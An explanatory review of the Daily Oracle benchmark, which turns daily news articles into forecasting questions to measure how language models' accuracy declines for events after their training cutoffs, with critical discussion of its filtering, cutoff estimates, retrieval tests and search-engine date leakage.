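# Daily Oracle: how language models' forecasting accuracy falls as their training data ages

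## How Daily Oracle turns news into forecasting questions

Daily Oracle is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge collections of text. It measures how well a model answers questions about events in the news, and how its accuracy changes with the date of those events. Dai, Teehan and Ren, all then at New York University, introduced it in November 2024 in *Are LLMs Prescient?*. Dai and colleagues gave a talk on it that year at a NeurIPS workshop and published the final version of the paper at ICML in July 2025. Both are major machine-learning conferences.

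The benchmark exists because most language models stop learning at some point, while the world keeps changing. Developers usually state a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) used the term temporal generalization for how well a model performs on material from after its training period. They measured it mainly by perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a lower probability to the words that actually come next. They trained two models of the same size on equal amounts of text. One model's training text ended in 2017, while the other's also included text from 2018 and 2019, the years the test articles came from. The outdated model's perplexity was 6% to 16% higher, depending on the collection of texts, and the gap widened as the test articles got newer.

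Perplexity has two drawbacks for this purpose. Computing it requires the model's internal probabilities, which the developers of closed models often keep private. A model's ability to predict words can also change without affecting its performance on anything a user cares about. In *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) gave BERT, an older language model, extra training on Reddit comments from a single month. It became slightly better at filling in hidden words in comments from that month, but no better at telling which of five political forums a comment came from. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) likewise found that pretrained models do not get worse with time on every task, but they chose tasks where the right answer does not depend on the date,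 such as spotting names and judging the tone of a review.

Lazaridou and colleagues had already tested models on current events with 438 questions, all from one template, about who held various government posts in 2019. Models whose training text ended earlier were less accurate. Dai and colleagues wanted a much broader test that would also update automatically every day.

### Dates and scores

Every question in Daily Oracle has a resolution date, the day its answer becomes known. Dai and colleagues use the publication date of the news article the question is based on. Whether a question tests memory or forecasting depends on the model's training cutoff. For a model with a cutoff in April 2023, a question that resolves in March 2022 tests memory, while one that resolves in March 2024 requires a forecast. Plotting a model's accuracy by month should show how it changes as the questions move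 past the cutoff.

The boundary between the two is less sharp than a stated cutoff suggests. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested models on successive versions of the same documents and found that effective cutoffs often lie far from the reported ones, and differ between sources within one model's training data. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, tried a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. They concede that it may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates the boundary by finding where a model's answers about dated events get worse, which for Grok-4 was late 2024. This uncertainty matters little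 for a curve that spans five years, but it matters a good deal for comparisons between the months just before a cutoff and the months just after.

Daily Oracle scores models by accuracy, the share of questions they answer correctly. Its prompts allow only "Yes" or "No", or the letter of an option, so there is no probability to score. Forecasters normally state probabilities, which are usually judged by the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability given to an event and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Daily Oracle counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model's accuracy can fall below chance even if the answers it does give are no worse than random guesses.

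Paleka and colleagues would accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure on yes/no questions, because it does not reward honest probabilities. This is a problem for a study of ageing, where a good forecaster should become less confident as events get further from its training data. Accuracy cannot distinguish a model that does this from one that stays confident and is wrong more often.

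### From article to question

Dai and colleagues take articles from Common Crawl News, a public archive that adds news pages every day, and keep only those from five American outlets: CBS News, CNBC, CNN, Forbes and NPR. Their budget limits them to six articles a day. They draw three at random and three from the day's biggest stories, which they find by clustering. To do this, they turn each article into a list of word weights, in which a word counts for more if it is frequent in that article and rare elsewhere. An algorithm then groups articles with similar lists. The authors discard the loosest groups and pick one article at random from each of the three largest that remain.

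OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 summarizes the articles, the stronger GPT-4 writes the questions, and GPT-3.5 filters them. The authors switched to a different model for writing questions in late 2024. One article, from May 6, 2024, reported that Minnesota legislators had announced a deal on minimum pay for rideshare drivers, and that Uber and Lyft had replied that they would leave if it became law.

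GPT-3.5 first summarizes the article and extracts one key point, which must be an event that is new on the day of publication. Daily Oracle discards articles with no such event, such as opinion pieces or advertisements. Without this step, the publication date would be a poor estimate of the resolution date, because an article can discuss events from months earlier.

GPT-4 then writes four questions, having been told to imagine testing people from a week or a month ago. Two are true/false questions that begin with "Will". One must have the answer "Yes" and the other "No", so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. The other two begin with phrases such as "What will" or "How many will" and become multiple-choice questions. All four must be in the future tense, name a time, and avoid anything that became public only with the article. For the Minnesota story, GPT-4 wrote a question about how Uber and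 Lyft would respond if the proposed rules became law. The answer was that they would plan to leave the market.

Next, GPT-4 receives the article, the question and the right answer, and writes three wrong options meant to be plausible but clearly false. For the Minnesota question, the wrong options were that the companies would stay and adjust their prices, develop another kind of service, or cut back without leaving. Random guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time.

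In the last step GPT-3.5 scores every question 0, 1 or 2 on seven principles:

1. Correctness: the article supports the answer.
2. Non-answerability before publication: earlier articles allow a guess but no definite answer.
3. Absence of leakage: the question gives away nothing that became public only with the article.
4. Objectivity: the answer rests on facts rather than on a journalist's opinion.
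5. A clear time element: "by May 2024" passes, "in the coming years" does not.
6. Public interest: the topic matters to more than a few people.
7. Non-obviousness: nobody can read the answer off the question.

A question needs 13 of the 14 points. It can lose one point in total, so a 0 on any single principle sinks it.

Six articles yield at most 24 questions a day, of which about 17 are kept on average, according to Dai and colleagues' project page. The benchmark keeps growing, but the published analysis uses a fixed subset of 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions that resolve between January 2020 and December 2024.

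Dai and colleagues test models on these questions in three settings. In the closed-book setting, the model gets only the question and the possible answers, and has to rely on its training. In the constrained open-book setting, it also gets news articles published before a set date, which a search program retrieves. In the gold article setting, it gets the article GPT-4 used to write the question, so the task becomes reading comprehension instead of forecasting.

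### How well the filter works

Much depends on GPT-3.5's judgment in the last step. To check it, four human annotators scored 60 questions, half true/false and half multiple-choice, using the same instructions as GPT-3.5. The model agreed with the annotators' consensus on whether to accept a question in 85% of cases. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 92%.

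The annotators agreed less well with one another. Dai and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average over the seven principles was 0.26. Agreement was highest on objectivity, at 0.66, and lowest, at 0.02, on whether a question was unanswerable before publication, which is the most important principle for a forecasting test.

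Kappa can be low even when annotators mostly agree, if nearly every item gets the same mark. Correctness has a kappa of only 0.11, yet GPT-3.5 matched the human consensus on it 97% of the time, so most questions were probably correct and a few stray marks lowered the figure. The same may be true of answerability, where the match was 83%. Even so, answerability's kappa of 0.02 means that the annotators did not pick out the same questions as faulty. The check therefore gives little reason to think that the filter catches questions whose answers were already in circulation.

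One of Daily Oracle's sample questions, for example, is how many US states the path of totality would cross in the solar eclipse of April 8, 2024, "as reported by February 2024". The question therefore resolves before the eclipse takes place. The options are 15, 10, 20 and 6, and the correct answer is 15. Astronomers calculate such paths many years ahead, and maps of this one were available long before February 2024. Almost the only uncertainty was whether to count Tennessee and Michigan, which the path barely touched.

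The eclipse question should have failed Daily Oracle's filter. The filter prompt prescribes 0 points for answerability if anyone, even an expert, could have found the answer with certainty in an earlier article. That would leave the question with at most 12 points, one short of the pass mark, so GPT-3.5 must have misapplied the rule by awarding at least one point for answerability. For a model trained on text from 2022, the question tests memory, regardless of when it resolves. Questions like this would tend to understate how much accuracy falls as training data ages, because an old model can still answer them correctly. The number of such questions is unknown.

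### What the news leaves out, and what a language model puts in

Daily Oracle generates questions only from what newspapers and broadcasters have reported. Dai and colleagues list this as a limitation, because events that could have happened but didn't rarely make the news, so few questions are about them. Paleka and colleagues criticize this more strongly, citing a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, and a sensible forecaster would answer no, unless they knew that the questions come from news articles, in which case they would correctly answer yes. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that over 90% of the dataset consists of questions this specific.

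GPT-4's instructions encourage the problem. One example question in the prompt asks whether children's sketches of violent scenes will be found at Pompeii by May 2024, which probably no one would have thought to ask in April.

The even split between "Yes" and "No" answers stops a model from scoring well by always saying yes, but it doesn't remove clues in the wording. One sample question with the answer "No" is whether the key prosecution witness in Donald Trump's New York hush-money trial will be someone other than Michael Cohen. The phrase "someone other than" is a fairly obvious hint. To measure how much such hints help, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier Daily Oracle questions and tested it on later ones, without any news articles. They report accuracy above 80% on true/false questions in their main text, and up to 80% on four-option questions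 in an appendix. On questions that people had written for forecasting sites, the same method reached only 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold.

This weakens any claim that a high score on Daily Oracle shows skill at forecasting. It matters less for the benchmark's main use, which is to track how accuracy changes over time. DeBERTa learned the clues from thousands of solved examples, and the models that Dai and colleagues test get no such training. A clue that is as common in the questions of 2020 as in those of 2024 also raises accuracy across the whole period without changing the trend, so the clues would distort the trend only if they became more or less common over the years.

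Dai and colleagues also make a fair case for not using questions written by people. They examined a collection of 50,343 such questions from five forecasting sites. In a random sample of 50, only 28% were well defined; some of the rest asked about the writer's own chess rating or gave no date. After quality filtering, the months before October 2022 had an average of 26 usable questions each. With so few, chance alone moves a month's accuracy by around ten percentage points, and the researchers could see no clear trend in the results. Daily Oracle has roughly 280 true/false questions a month, which reduces that noise to about three points. They claim only that their questions are numerous and uniform enough to show change over time, not that they are better individually.

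The other built-in bias comes from having a language model write both the questions and the wrong options. Dai and colleagues suspect that the invented options are often less likely than the truth, which would help explain why models beat chance by more on multiple-choice questions than on true/false ones. The question-writing model also has its own knowledge cutoff. When it invents wrong options for an event in 2020, it can draw on what it knows about that year, but for an event after its cutoff, it has only the article and older knowledge of the world. The wrong options could then become easier or harder to spot over time for reasons unrelated to the age of the model being tested. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an outdated question-writing model will make the benchmark less reliable in the long run. They propose to upgrade it, though an upgrade can also change how difficult the questions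 are.

The later paper *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also describes a method for generating forecasting questions from Common Crawl News, but the model gives a short answer in its own words instead of choosing from a list of options. The questions therefore need no invented alternatives, though they still come only from reported events.

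## Accuracy without access to news, 2020 to 2024

All eight models that Dai and colleagues tested in the closed-book setting were less accurate on the events of 2024 than on those of 2020. Between the start and the end of the period, the models' average accuracy fell from 64.68% to 50.74% on true/false questions, a loss of about 14 percentage points, and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple-choice questions, a loss of less than 7. The relative declines were 21.55% and 11.33%. In their lay summary for ICML, Dai and colleagues give these as about 22% and 11% without saying that they are relative, so readers could easily mistake them for percentage points.

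The models are Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and five smaller models that anyone can download: Mixtral-8x7B and Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral, Llama-3-8B from Meta, Qwen-2-7B from Alibaba and Gemma-2-2B from Google. All eight came out in 2024 or earlier. In May 2026, the text of Dai and colleagues' project site still named no other models and described data up to December 2024. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) applies the benchmark to more models in its training experiments, including Llama-3.1-8B, also from 2024.

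The table gives figures from the paper's first version, which covers 2024 only through September. The yearly changes are also relative, so a fall from 60% to 57% counts as −5%.

| Model | Stated cutoff | True/false, 2020 → 2024 (%) | Yearly change before / after cutoff (%) | Multiple choice, 2020 → 2024 (%) | Yearly change before / after cutoff (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | 81.2 → 66.3 | −4.77 / −11.97 | 76.9 → 61.8 | −6.26 / −12.82 |
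| GPT-4 | Apr 2023 | 69.7 → 57.9 | −5.83 / −1.96 | 70.6 → 51.0 | −4.23 / −18.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | Sept 2021 | 62.9 → 57.8 | −4.33 / −3.43 | 50.3 → 42.3 | +0.14 / −0.46 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mar 2023 | 65.1 → 56.4 | −1.95 / −6.50 | 52.4 → 46.0 | −2.21 / −1.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Jul 2024 | 58.7 → 55.9 | −1.41 / −5.28 | 47.9 → 43.7 | −4.46 / −2.33 |
| Qwen-2-7B | unknown | 62.4 → 53.1 | – | 55.3 → 47.9 | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B | unknown | 57.8 → 36.3 | – | 57.4 → 45.1 | – |
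| Mistral-7B | unknown | 57.6 → 41.9 | – | 50.1 → 44.1 | – |

True/false accuracy fell most steeply for Mixtral-8x7B and Mistral-7B, partly because they often refused to answer, which counts as an error. They refused roughly 10–30% of true/false questions and 1.5–8% of multiple-choice questions, and both refused true/false questions more often as the events got later. If Mixtral refused 30% of the true/false questions in 2024, its 36.3% accuracy would mean it got about 52% of the others right, which is close to guessing. The other six models refused less than 5% of the time, and most almost never refused. Dai and colleagues found that accuracy still declines when they leave refusals out, but refusals make the average fall look larger. Without the two Mistral models, average true/false accuracy falls from 66.7% to 57.9%, instead of from 64.4% to 53.2%.

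Guessing would score 50% on true/false questions and 25% on multiple-choice questions. Leaving out the Mistral models, the average margin above chance on true/false questions roughly halved, from about 17 points to 8. On multiple-choice questions, the average margin for all eight models shrank by a little under a third. A model that starts near 60% on true/false questions has little room to fall, so a small decline does not mean that it ages well. Gemma-2-2B has the smallest average yearly decline of the eight, but it was among the weakest from the beginning.

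### How much depends on the last month

The headline figures compare accuracy at the two ends of the period, so they can change a lot when the period is extended. The first version of the paper, with data up to September 2024, reported that multiple-choice accuracy fell by 23.26%, to 44.74%. With three more months of data, final accuracy rose to 51.69% and the reported fall halved. Final true/false accuracy barely changed, from 51.65% to 50.74%.

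Both end points appear to be single months. One model's monthly score varies by about three points by chance, so chance would not usually produce a seven-point difference between two months when scores are averaged over eight models. Dai and colleagues switched their question-writing model from GPT-4 to the newer GPT-4o in late 2024, and GPT-4o may have written easier multiple-choice questions, for instance by making the wrong options less convincing.

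The number of questions in each version gives some support to this idea. Up to September 2024, the benchmark gained about 282 true/false questions and 244 multiple-choice questions a month. In the following three months, it gained about 234 and 274 a month, so most new questions were now multiple-choice. The questions, or how the filter treated them, had evidently changed. That does not prove that the new multiple-choice questions were easier, and nobody has tested this by having GPT-4 and GPT-4o write questions from the same articles.

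Yearly averages are much steadier between the two versions. Across the eight models, average true/false accuracy fell from 64.4% in 2020 to 53.2% in 2024 in the first version, and to 52.5% in the final one. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 57.6% to 47.7% in the first version and 48.2% in the final one. A fall of about ten to twelve points on both kinds of question therefore summarizes the results better than either headline figure.

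### Before, at and after the cutoff

Dai and colleagues describe a gradual decline in the months before a model's cutoff and, for several models, a rapid one afterwards. Three different processes could be at work:

- A model may know less about events shortly before its cutoff, because people had written less about them by the time its developers collected the training data.
- At the cutoff it stops knowing the answers and has to forecast.
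- Its forecasts may then get worse as its picture of the world gets older.

Only the last of these is a decay of forecasting ability. The other two concern what the model remembers.

Loss of memory before the training cutoff accounts for a good part of the total decline in accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's true/false accuracy fell from 81.2% in 2020 to 74.4% in 2023, and its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 76.9% to 69.4%. These drops, all before the model's stated cutoff of April 2024, make up about half of its decline.

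*LLMLagBench* confirms that this model's knowledge declines gradually before it ends. The benchmark scores models from 0 to 2 on their knowledge of each month's news events, and it includes the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Dai and colleagues used. That version scored between about 1.4 and 1.9 in nearly every month until August 2023, between 1.1 and 1.5 for the next six months, 0.54 in March 2024 and zero in May. Not every model shows this gradual decline. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, averaged about 1.8 for each year from 2021 to 2023 and stayed near that level until a sudden drop in December 2024.

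For the five models with a stated training cutoff, accuracy declined faster after the cutoff in six of ten comparisons across true/false and multiple-choice questions. The most extreme case is GPT-4 on multiple choice, where accuracy fell by 4.23% a year before the cutoff and 18.54% a year after it in the final version of the paper. On true/false questions, GPT-4's decline slowed from 5.83% a year to about 2%.

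These figures cannot isolate a decline in forecasting ability. A year-on-year change compares a month with the same month a year earlier, so for the first twelve months after a model's cutoff, the earlier month falls before the cutoff. Even in the final version, the data end eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cutoff and five months after Gemma-2-2B's. Every "after" comparison for these two models therefore compares questions they had to forecast with questions whose answers they could have remembered.

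The before and after columns are also hard to reconcile with each model's overall average. GPT-3.5's multiple-choice accuracy rose by 0.14% per year before its cutoff and fell by 0.46% per year after it, yet the first version gives its overall average as a fall of 4.25% per year. In seven of the ten cases, the overall average is not between the two figures, as it would have to be if Dai and colleagues had sorted the same yearly changes into two groups.

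The plain yearly accuracies are easier to interpret, and they are compatible with a single drop even for GPT-4. Its multiple-choice accuracy was 66.75% in 2022, 56.40% in 2023 and 50.96% in 2024. If it had stayed at 66.75% until its cutoff at the end of April 2023, it would have had to score about 51% over the remaining eight months to average 56.40% for the year. That is almost exactly its 2024 score. A gradual decline could produce the same averages, so they fit either pattern.

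Dai and colleagues also examined the slope of each model's multiple-choice accuracy over time. They smoothed the curve over five months, fitted a straight line to the first ten months, and refitted it as they added each later month, giving older months slightly less weight. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B, the slope after the cutoff eventually became steeper than at any time before it.

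This method also cannot distinguish a single drop from a continuing decline. GPT-4 had 40 months of data before its cutoff. If accuracy is flat for those months, drops once and then stays flat at the lower level, the fitted line keeps getting steeper for more than a year and a half after the drop, because each new month at the lower level pulls the end of the line further down.

GPT-3.5 has the longest period of data after its training cutoff, 39 months in the final version, and it shows little decay. Between 2023 and 2024 its accuracy rose slightly, from 57.1% to 57.8% on true/false questions and from 41.4% to 42.3% on multiple choice. Its accuracy may have had little room to fall. A model that knows nothing about recent events can still beat chance on multiple choice by rejecting implausible options, so the practical minimum there may be close to 40%.

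Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by about two points on each kind of question between 2023 and 2024, when nearly all the questions came after its cutoff. The decline is consistent with decay, but it is small.

### Where the cutoff really is

These comparisons also depend on stated cutoffs, which are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish them to warn users about outdated answers, not to help researchers separate training data from test questions. A stated date may cover only the main training text, and the examples of preferred answers that developers collect later can contain newer information. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated date, or counting only events after the model's release.

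GPT-3.5's stated cutoff is September 2021, but the version in Daily Oracle still scored between 0.7 and 1.1 on *LLMLagBench* for nearly every month from October 2021 to April 2022, before falling to 0.18 in May. Daily Oracle treats those seven months as forecasting, but its questions from that period partly tested the model's memory. Dai and colleagues give Gemma-2-2B's cutoff as July 2024, which is doubtful because Google released the model at the end of that month, so its training must have ended earlier.

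Errors in the other direction are common too. Anthropic states a cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, but the model's score had already fallen to 0.21 for events in March 2025. Some of this drop may come from the model declining to answer questions it could have answered. *LLMLagBench* tells models to admit when they don't know, and it notes that a model may have learned to decline questions about events that were in its training data.

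### Whether later questions are harder

Accuracy could also have fallen because the questions got harder. Difficulty varies from month to month in tests of this kind. On *LLMLagBench*, most models do worse with events from August 2021 than with events from July or September, which must have more to do with the questions than with the models.

The timing of the falls is one way to check whether harder questions are the only cause. If they were, all models' accuracy should fall at the same time, whereas a fall caused by answers no longer being in the training data should follow each model's own cutoff. On multiple choice, GPT-3.5 had its largest fall between yearly averages in 2022, GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, which matches the order of their cutoffs. But Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B had their largest fall in 2022, before their stated cutoffs, and the two Mistral models also had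 theirs in 2022.

Dai and colleagues observe that accuracy starts to fall faster around September 2021 for all models, particularly on multiple choice. They suggest that common collections of training text contain more material from before that date than after it, and that more websites have blocked the programs that collect such text since ChatGPT appeared. The benchmark could also be a cause. GPT-3.5, which summarizes the articles and filters the questions, has a training cutoff of September 2021, and it may filter questions differently when its training data covers the events. The results do not show which explanation is right.

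GPT-3.5's accuracy rose slightly from 2023 to 2024, which suggests that the questions did not get much harder. Over the same period, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by about eight points on both kinds of question. Harder questions are therefore unlikely to explain Claude's fall, though GPT-3.5 would be a poor gauge of difficulty if its accuracy was already as low as it could go.

Stronger evidence comes from *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models can ignore what they learned after a certain date when a prompt tells them to. The researchers gave nine models 477 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The instruction closed only 48% of the performance gap between questions from before the models' cutoffs and questions from after them. The researchers then had to show that the gap came from knowledge of the outcomes and not from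 harder questions.

The first comparison was between two models on the same questions, which resolved in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model whose cutoff is listed as January 2025 in this comparison, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, the two scored about the same, at 0.23 and 0.21 respectively.

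Human forecasts from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so people found both sets about equally hard. The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier set and 0.24 on the later one.

The human comparison is more convincing than the DeepSeek result, which depends on a stated cutoff. Li and colleagues also list that cutoff as December 2024. On *LLMLagBench*, the preceding model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores almost zero for every month from August 2024. If V3.2's knowledge ends at the same point, it could not have remembered outcomes from the last quarter of that year, so something else must explain its better score.

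Li and colleagues sorted questions into those that resolved before every model's cutoff and those that resolved after all of them. In quarterly scores for two models, they found a sudden worsening at the cutoff, of 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. This happens when the answers are no longer in a model's training data. To measure decay after the cutoff, they would have to test one model on questions that resolve at increasing intervals, such as two, twelve and twenty-four months, and use human forecasts to check that difficulty stays the same. Their human comparison also covers only Metaculus questions, so it doesn't show whether Daily Oracle's own questions became harder between 2020 and 2024.

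Results on questions from forecasting sites are also inconclusive. Dai and colleagues tested models on 12,438 unfiltered questions and 3,232 filtered ones, after balancing the "Yes" and "No" answers, and found no clear trend in accuracy. They attribute this to poor wording, the scarcity of early questions, and a changing mix of sources and topics, with more sport in later periods.

Questions are scarce only in the early part of the curve. The unfiltered set has about 40 questions a month before October 2022, so more than nine tenths of it must come from later months, where a steady decline should have been easier to see. Poor wording and the changing mix of topics could still hide a decline, but the gradual one that Dai and colleagues report has so far appeared clearly only on questions that a language model wrote from the news.

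## What supplying news articles repairs

If models do worse on later events only because they have not seen the news, giving them the news should help. Dai and colleagues tested this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of texts and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. Their collection contains about 1.25 million English-language articles published between January 2019 and December 2024.

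For each question, the program selects five articles using BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, and adds up to 512 words of each to the prompt. BM25 ranks articles higher when they share words with the question, especially rare words. It doesn't consider dates, so an article from 2019 can outrank one from last week.

The program never retrieves articles from the day a question resolves or later, since they might contain the answer. The researchers can also set a RAG cutoff, a date after which the program ignores articles. If the two limits differ, the earlier one applies.

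If a question resolves on May 15, 2024 and the RAG cutoff is September 2023, the program can search articles from January 2019 up to the cutoff, so even the newest is about eight months older than the event. Without a RAG cutoff, it can search up to May 14 (or May 13, on a literal reading of the paper's formula). For a question that resolves in March 2022, the same cutoff has no effect, because the search already stops before the event.

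The question about Uber and Lyft in Minnesota shows how retrieval can help. Without articles, Mixtral-8x7B answered that the companies would reduce their services. With a RAG cutoff of March 1, 2024, the retrieved articles included two from May 2023 about Uber's threats to cut service or leave the state over an earlier pay bill, and Mixtral correctly answered that the companies would plan to leave. The articles made the question much easier because Uber was repeating a threat from the year before.

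### Results with retrieved articles

Mixtral answers true/false questions more accurately when the RAG cutoff, the latest publication date of the articles it can retrieve, is later. Just after each cutoff, its accuracy drops below the level it reaches with articles up to the day before a question resolves, so recent news helps.

Retrieval does not help every model. Llama-3-8B has a stated training cutoff of March 2023. If the RAG cutoff is earlier than that, the model can do worse on multiple-choice questions with articles than without them. With RAG cutoffs of September 2023 and March 2024, it improves significantly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet does worse with retrieved articles than without. Dai and colleagues suggest that irrelevant or confusing articles reduce the accuracy of a model that already contains a lot of information about world events.

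Claude's result is weak evidence about forecasting, though. Claude's stated cutoff is April 2024, and the researchers ended its retrieval tests in September 2024 for lack of money, so the questions from 52 of the 57 months mostly test its memory. Because the retrieved articles all predate the event, they can rarely confirm an outcome that Claude remembers, but they can easily suggest a different one.

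Accuracy still declines over time at every RAG cutoff. A decline is expected with a fixed cutoff, because the gap between the newest article and the event grows each month. The test without a RAG cutoff is more informative, since the program can always find news from just before the event. But the amount of news it searches grows from one year for a question from January 2020 to nearly six for one from December 2024. Because BM25 ignores dates, more and more old articles can take the five places.

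Dai and colleagues publish their retrieval results only as charts, so there is no exact figure for how much of the decline retrieval repairs.

### When the article contains the answer

Most models score around 90% when given the article a question is based on (the gold article setting). GPT-3.5 does considerably worse, particularly on true/false questions, although Dai and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning could help it. Most models' accuracy still declines over time, even though they only need to read the article to answer.

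Refusals become much rarer as the articles get more useful. Mixtral refuses 14–28% of questions in the closed-book setting, 3–15% with retrieved articles and 0.5–4.2% with the gold article. Refusals don't explain the decline in accuracy, which remains when the researchers leave them out.

Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations, the associations between words, names and facts learned in training, are outdated. Retrieval cannot update these representations, so the researchers recommend continued pretraining, which is further training on newer text.

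The idea is plausible, since an article from 2024 may mention people and products that hardly appeared in older training text. But Röttger and Pierrehumbert's experiment with BERT suggests that a model can have trouble with new wording without doing worse at the task.

The gold article results could also have other explanations, such as more mistakes in the answer key in later years. If 5% of the answers were wrong in 2020 and 8% in 2024, a perfect reader's score would fall from 95% to 92%. The human check of 60 questions found few wrong answers, but it was far too small to detect such a change. GPT-3.5's filtering may also have missed more errors about events after its own cutoff.

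The articles or questions could also have become harder to understand, for instance if GPT-4 generated questions about less prominent details. A change in topics is a less likely cause, since the mix stayed fairly stable.

Memory could also play a part, because a model that misreads an article from 2020 may still remember what happened. Suppose a model misreads 12% of articles in both 2020 and 2024, then relies on memory or guesswork, which gives the right answer 65% of the time for 2020 events and 55% for 2024 events. Its accuracy would fall from 95.8% to 94.6%. Memory could therefore explain a slight decline, but is unlikely to explain a large one.

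A model may also rely on what it learned in training over the article, even though its information about who holds an office or what something costs becomes increasingly wrong after its cutoff. The gold article prompt could make this more likely, because it still describes the model as an expert in forecasting and the article only as something that "may help".

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examines why models with search tools fail to use available evidence, testing them on facts that changed after their training cutoffs. One of its measures is how often a model searches without opening any of the pages it finds. In the gold article setting, the text is already in the prompt, so this cannot happen, but the model can still ignore the article.

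Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, provide indirect evidence that false memories make forecasts worse. They tested four recent models without search, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For each forecast, they checked what the model remembered about ten similar past events. Forecasts were worst when the model remembered wrong outcomes, and this link was about three times as strong as the link for outcomes it could not recall. This is only a correlation, and thin training data on a topic could cause both the false memories and the poor forecasts. The models also received no articles, so the experiment does not show whether an article can correct a false memory.

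False memories are also a kind of outdated knowledge, but training a model to rely on its sources might fix them without newer text, so it matters which explanation is right.

A better test would give the same gold articles and questions to two models that differ only in when their training data ends. If both models' accuracy declined equally, the cause would be the questions, the articles or the answer key. If the older model fell further behind on events after its cutoff, the cause would be its outdated training. Researchers could also change the outcome reported in each article. A model that relies on the text should give the changed answer equally often for every year, while one that relies on memory would give it less often for events before its cutoff.

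### Why a fixed archive is safer than a search engine

A test on past events is only fair if the model sees nothing from after the date of the forecast. Search engines' date filters are unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with its date filter set to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

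Many websites update a page without changing its date. One search returned a missile database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. An old article can also appear beside links to new headlines. Paleka and colleagues point out that the order of the results can leak information too. When they searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, Google ranked pages about US politics highly, although the date had no strong link to politics until January 2021. A simple word-matching formula such as BM25 has not learned such associations.

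Leaks can make a model look like a much better forecaster than it is. El Lahib and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. The model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.108 with pages containing major leaks and 0.242 with only leak-free pages, about the same as the 0.244 it scored with no pages.

A fixed archive avoids most of these problems, but newspapers sometimes report an event late, so an article from the day before a question's official resolution date may already contain the answer. For this reason, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* uses only articles from at least a month before resolution. Daily Oracle has no such gap, so its most recent articles may help partly because they contain the answer.

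### Models that search repeatedly and reason

Daily Oracle's retrieval test is basic by current standards. It runs one keyword search and prompts the model to answer immediately, whereas current systems write their own queries, search several times and reason before they answer.

Later studies mostly find that news helps such models, even when researchers try to prevent leaks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, searching an archive by meaning instead of shared words raised accuracy by 9–18%, depending on the model. Adding more than five passages helped little. *Hindcast* (2026) tested nine models on 216 questions from prediction markets, and access to an archive improved the Brier scores of eight. Accuracy rose most on questions that the archive covered well and hardly changed on those it didn't cover.

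*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) let four recent models run up to four searches per question, covering news up to the day before resolution. A separate model removed results that appeared to contain later information. The four models scored 41–45 out of 100 without search and 56–61 with it. With the search engine's date filter alone, they scored 72–73. Leaks must explain some of that extra gain, but not necessarily all of it, because the separate model also removed harmless material such as schedules of future events.

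In the same study, more reasoning helped some models but not others. GPT-5.4 gained about six points at a higher reasoning setting, while Kimi K2.5 gained only 0.3 points with reasoning switched on, a difference well within the range of chance.

Accuracy seems to depend heavily on how close the news is to the event, as it did for Mixtral. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), average accuracy was 58.7% without search, 68.8% with it, and 74.7% when models could search up to a day before resolution. Timing may help explain why leak-free pages did not help gpt-oss-120b, since El Lahib and colleagues allowed only pages from before a question opened, which can be long before it resolves. They also supplied an average of more than 70 pages per question, so useful information may have been hard to find.

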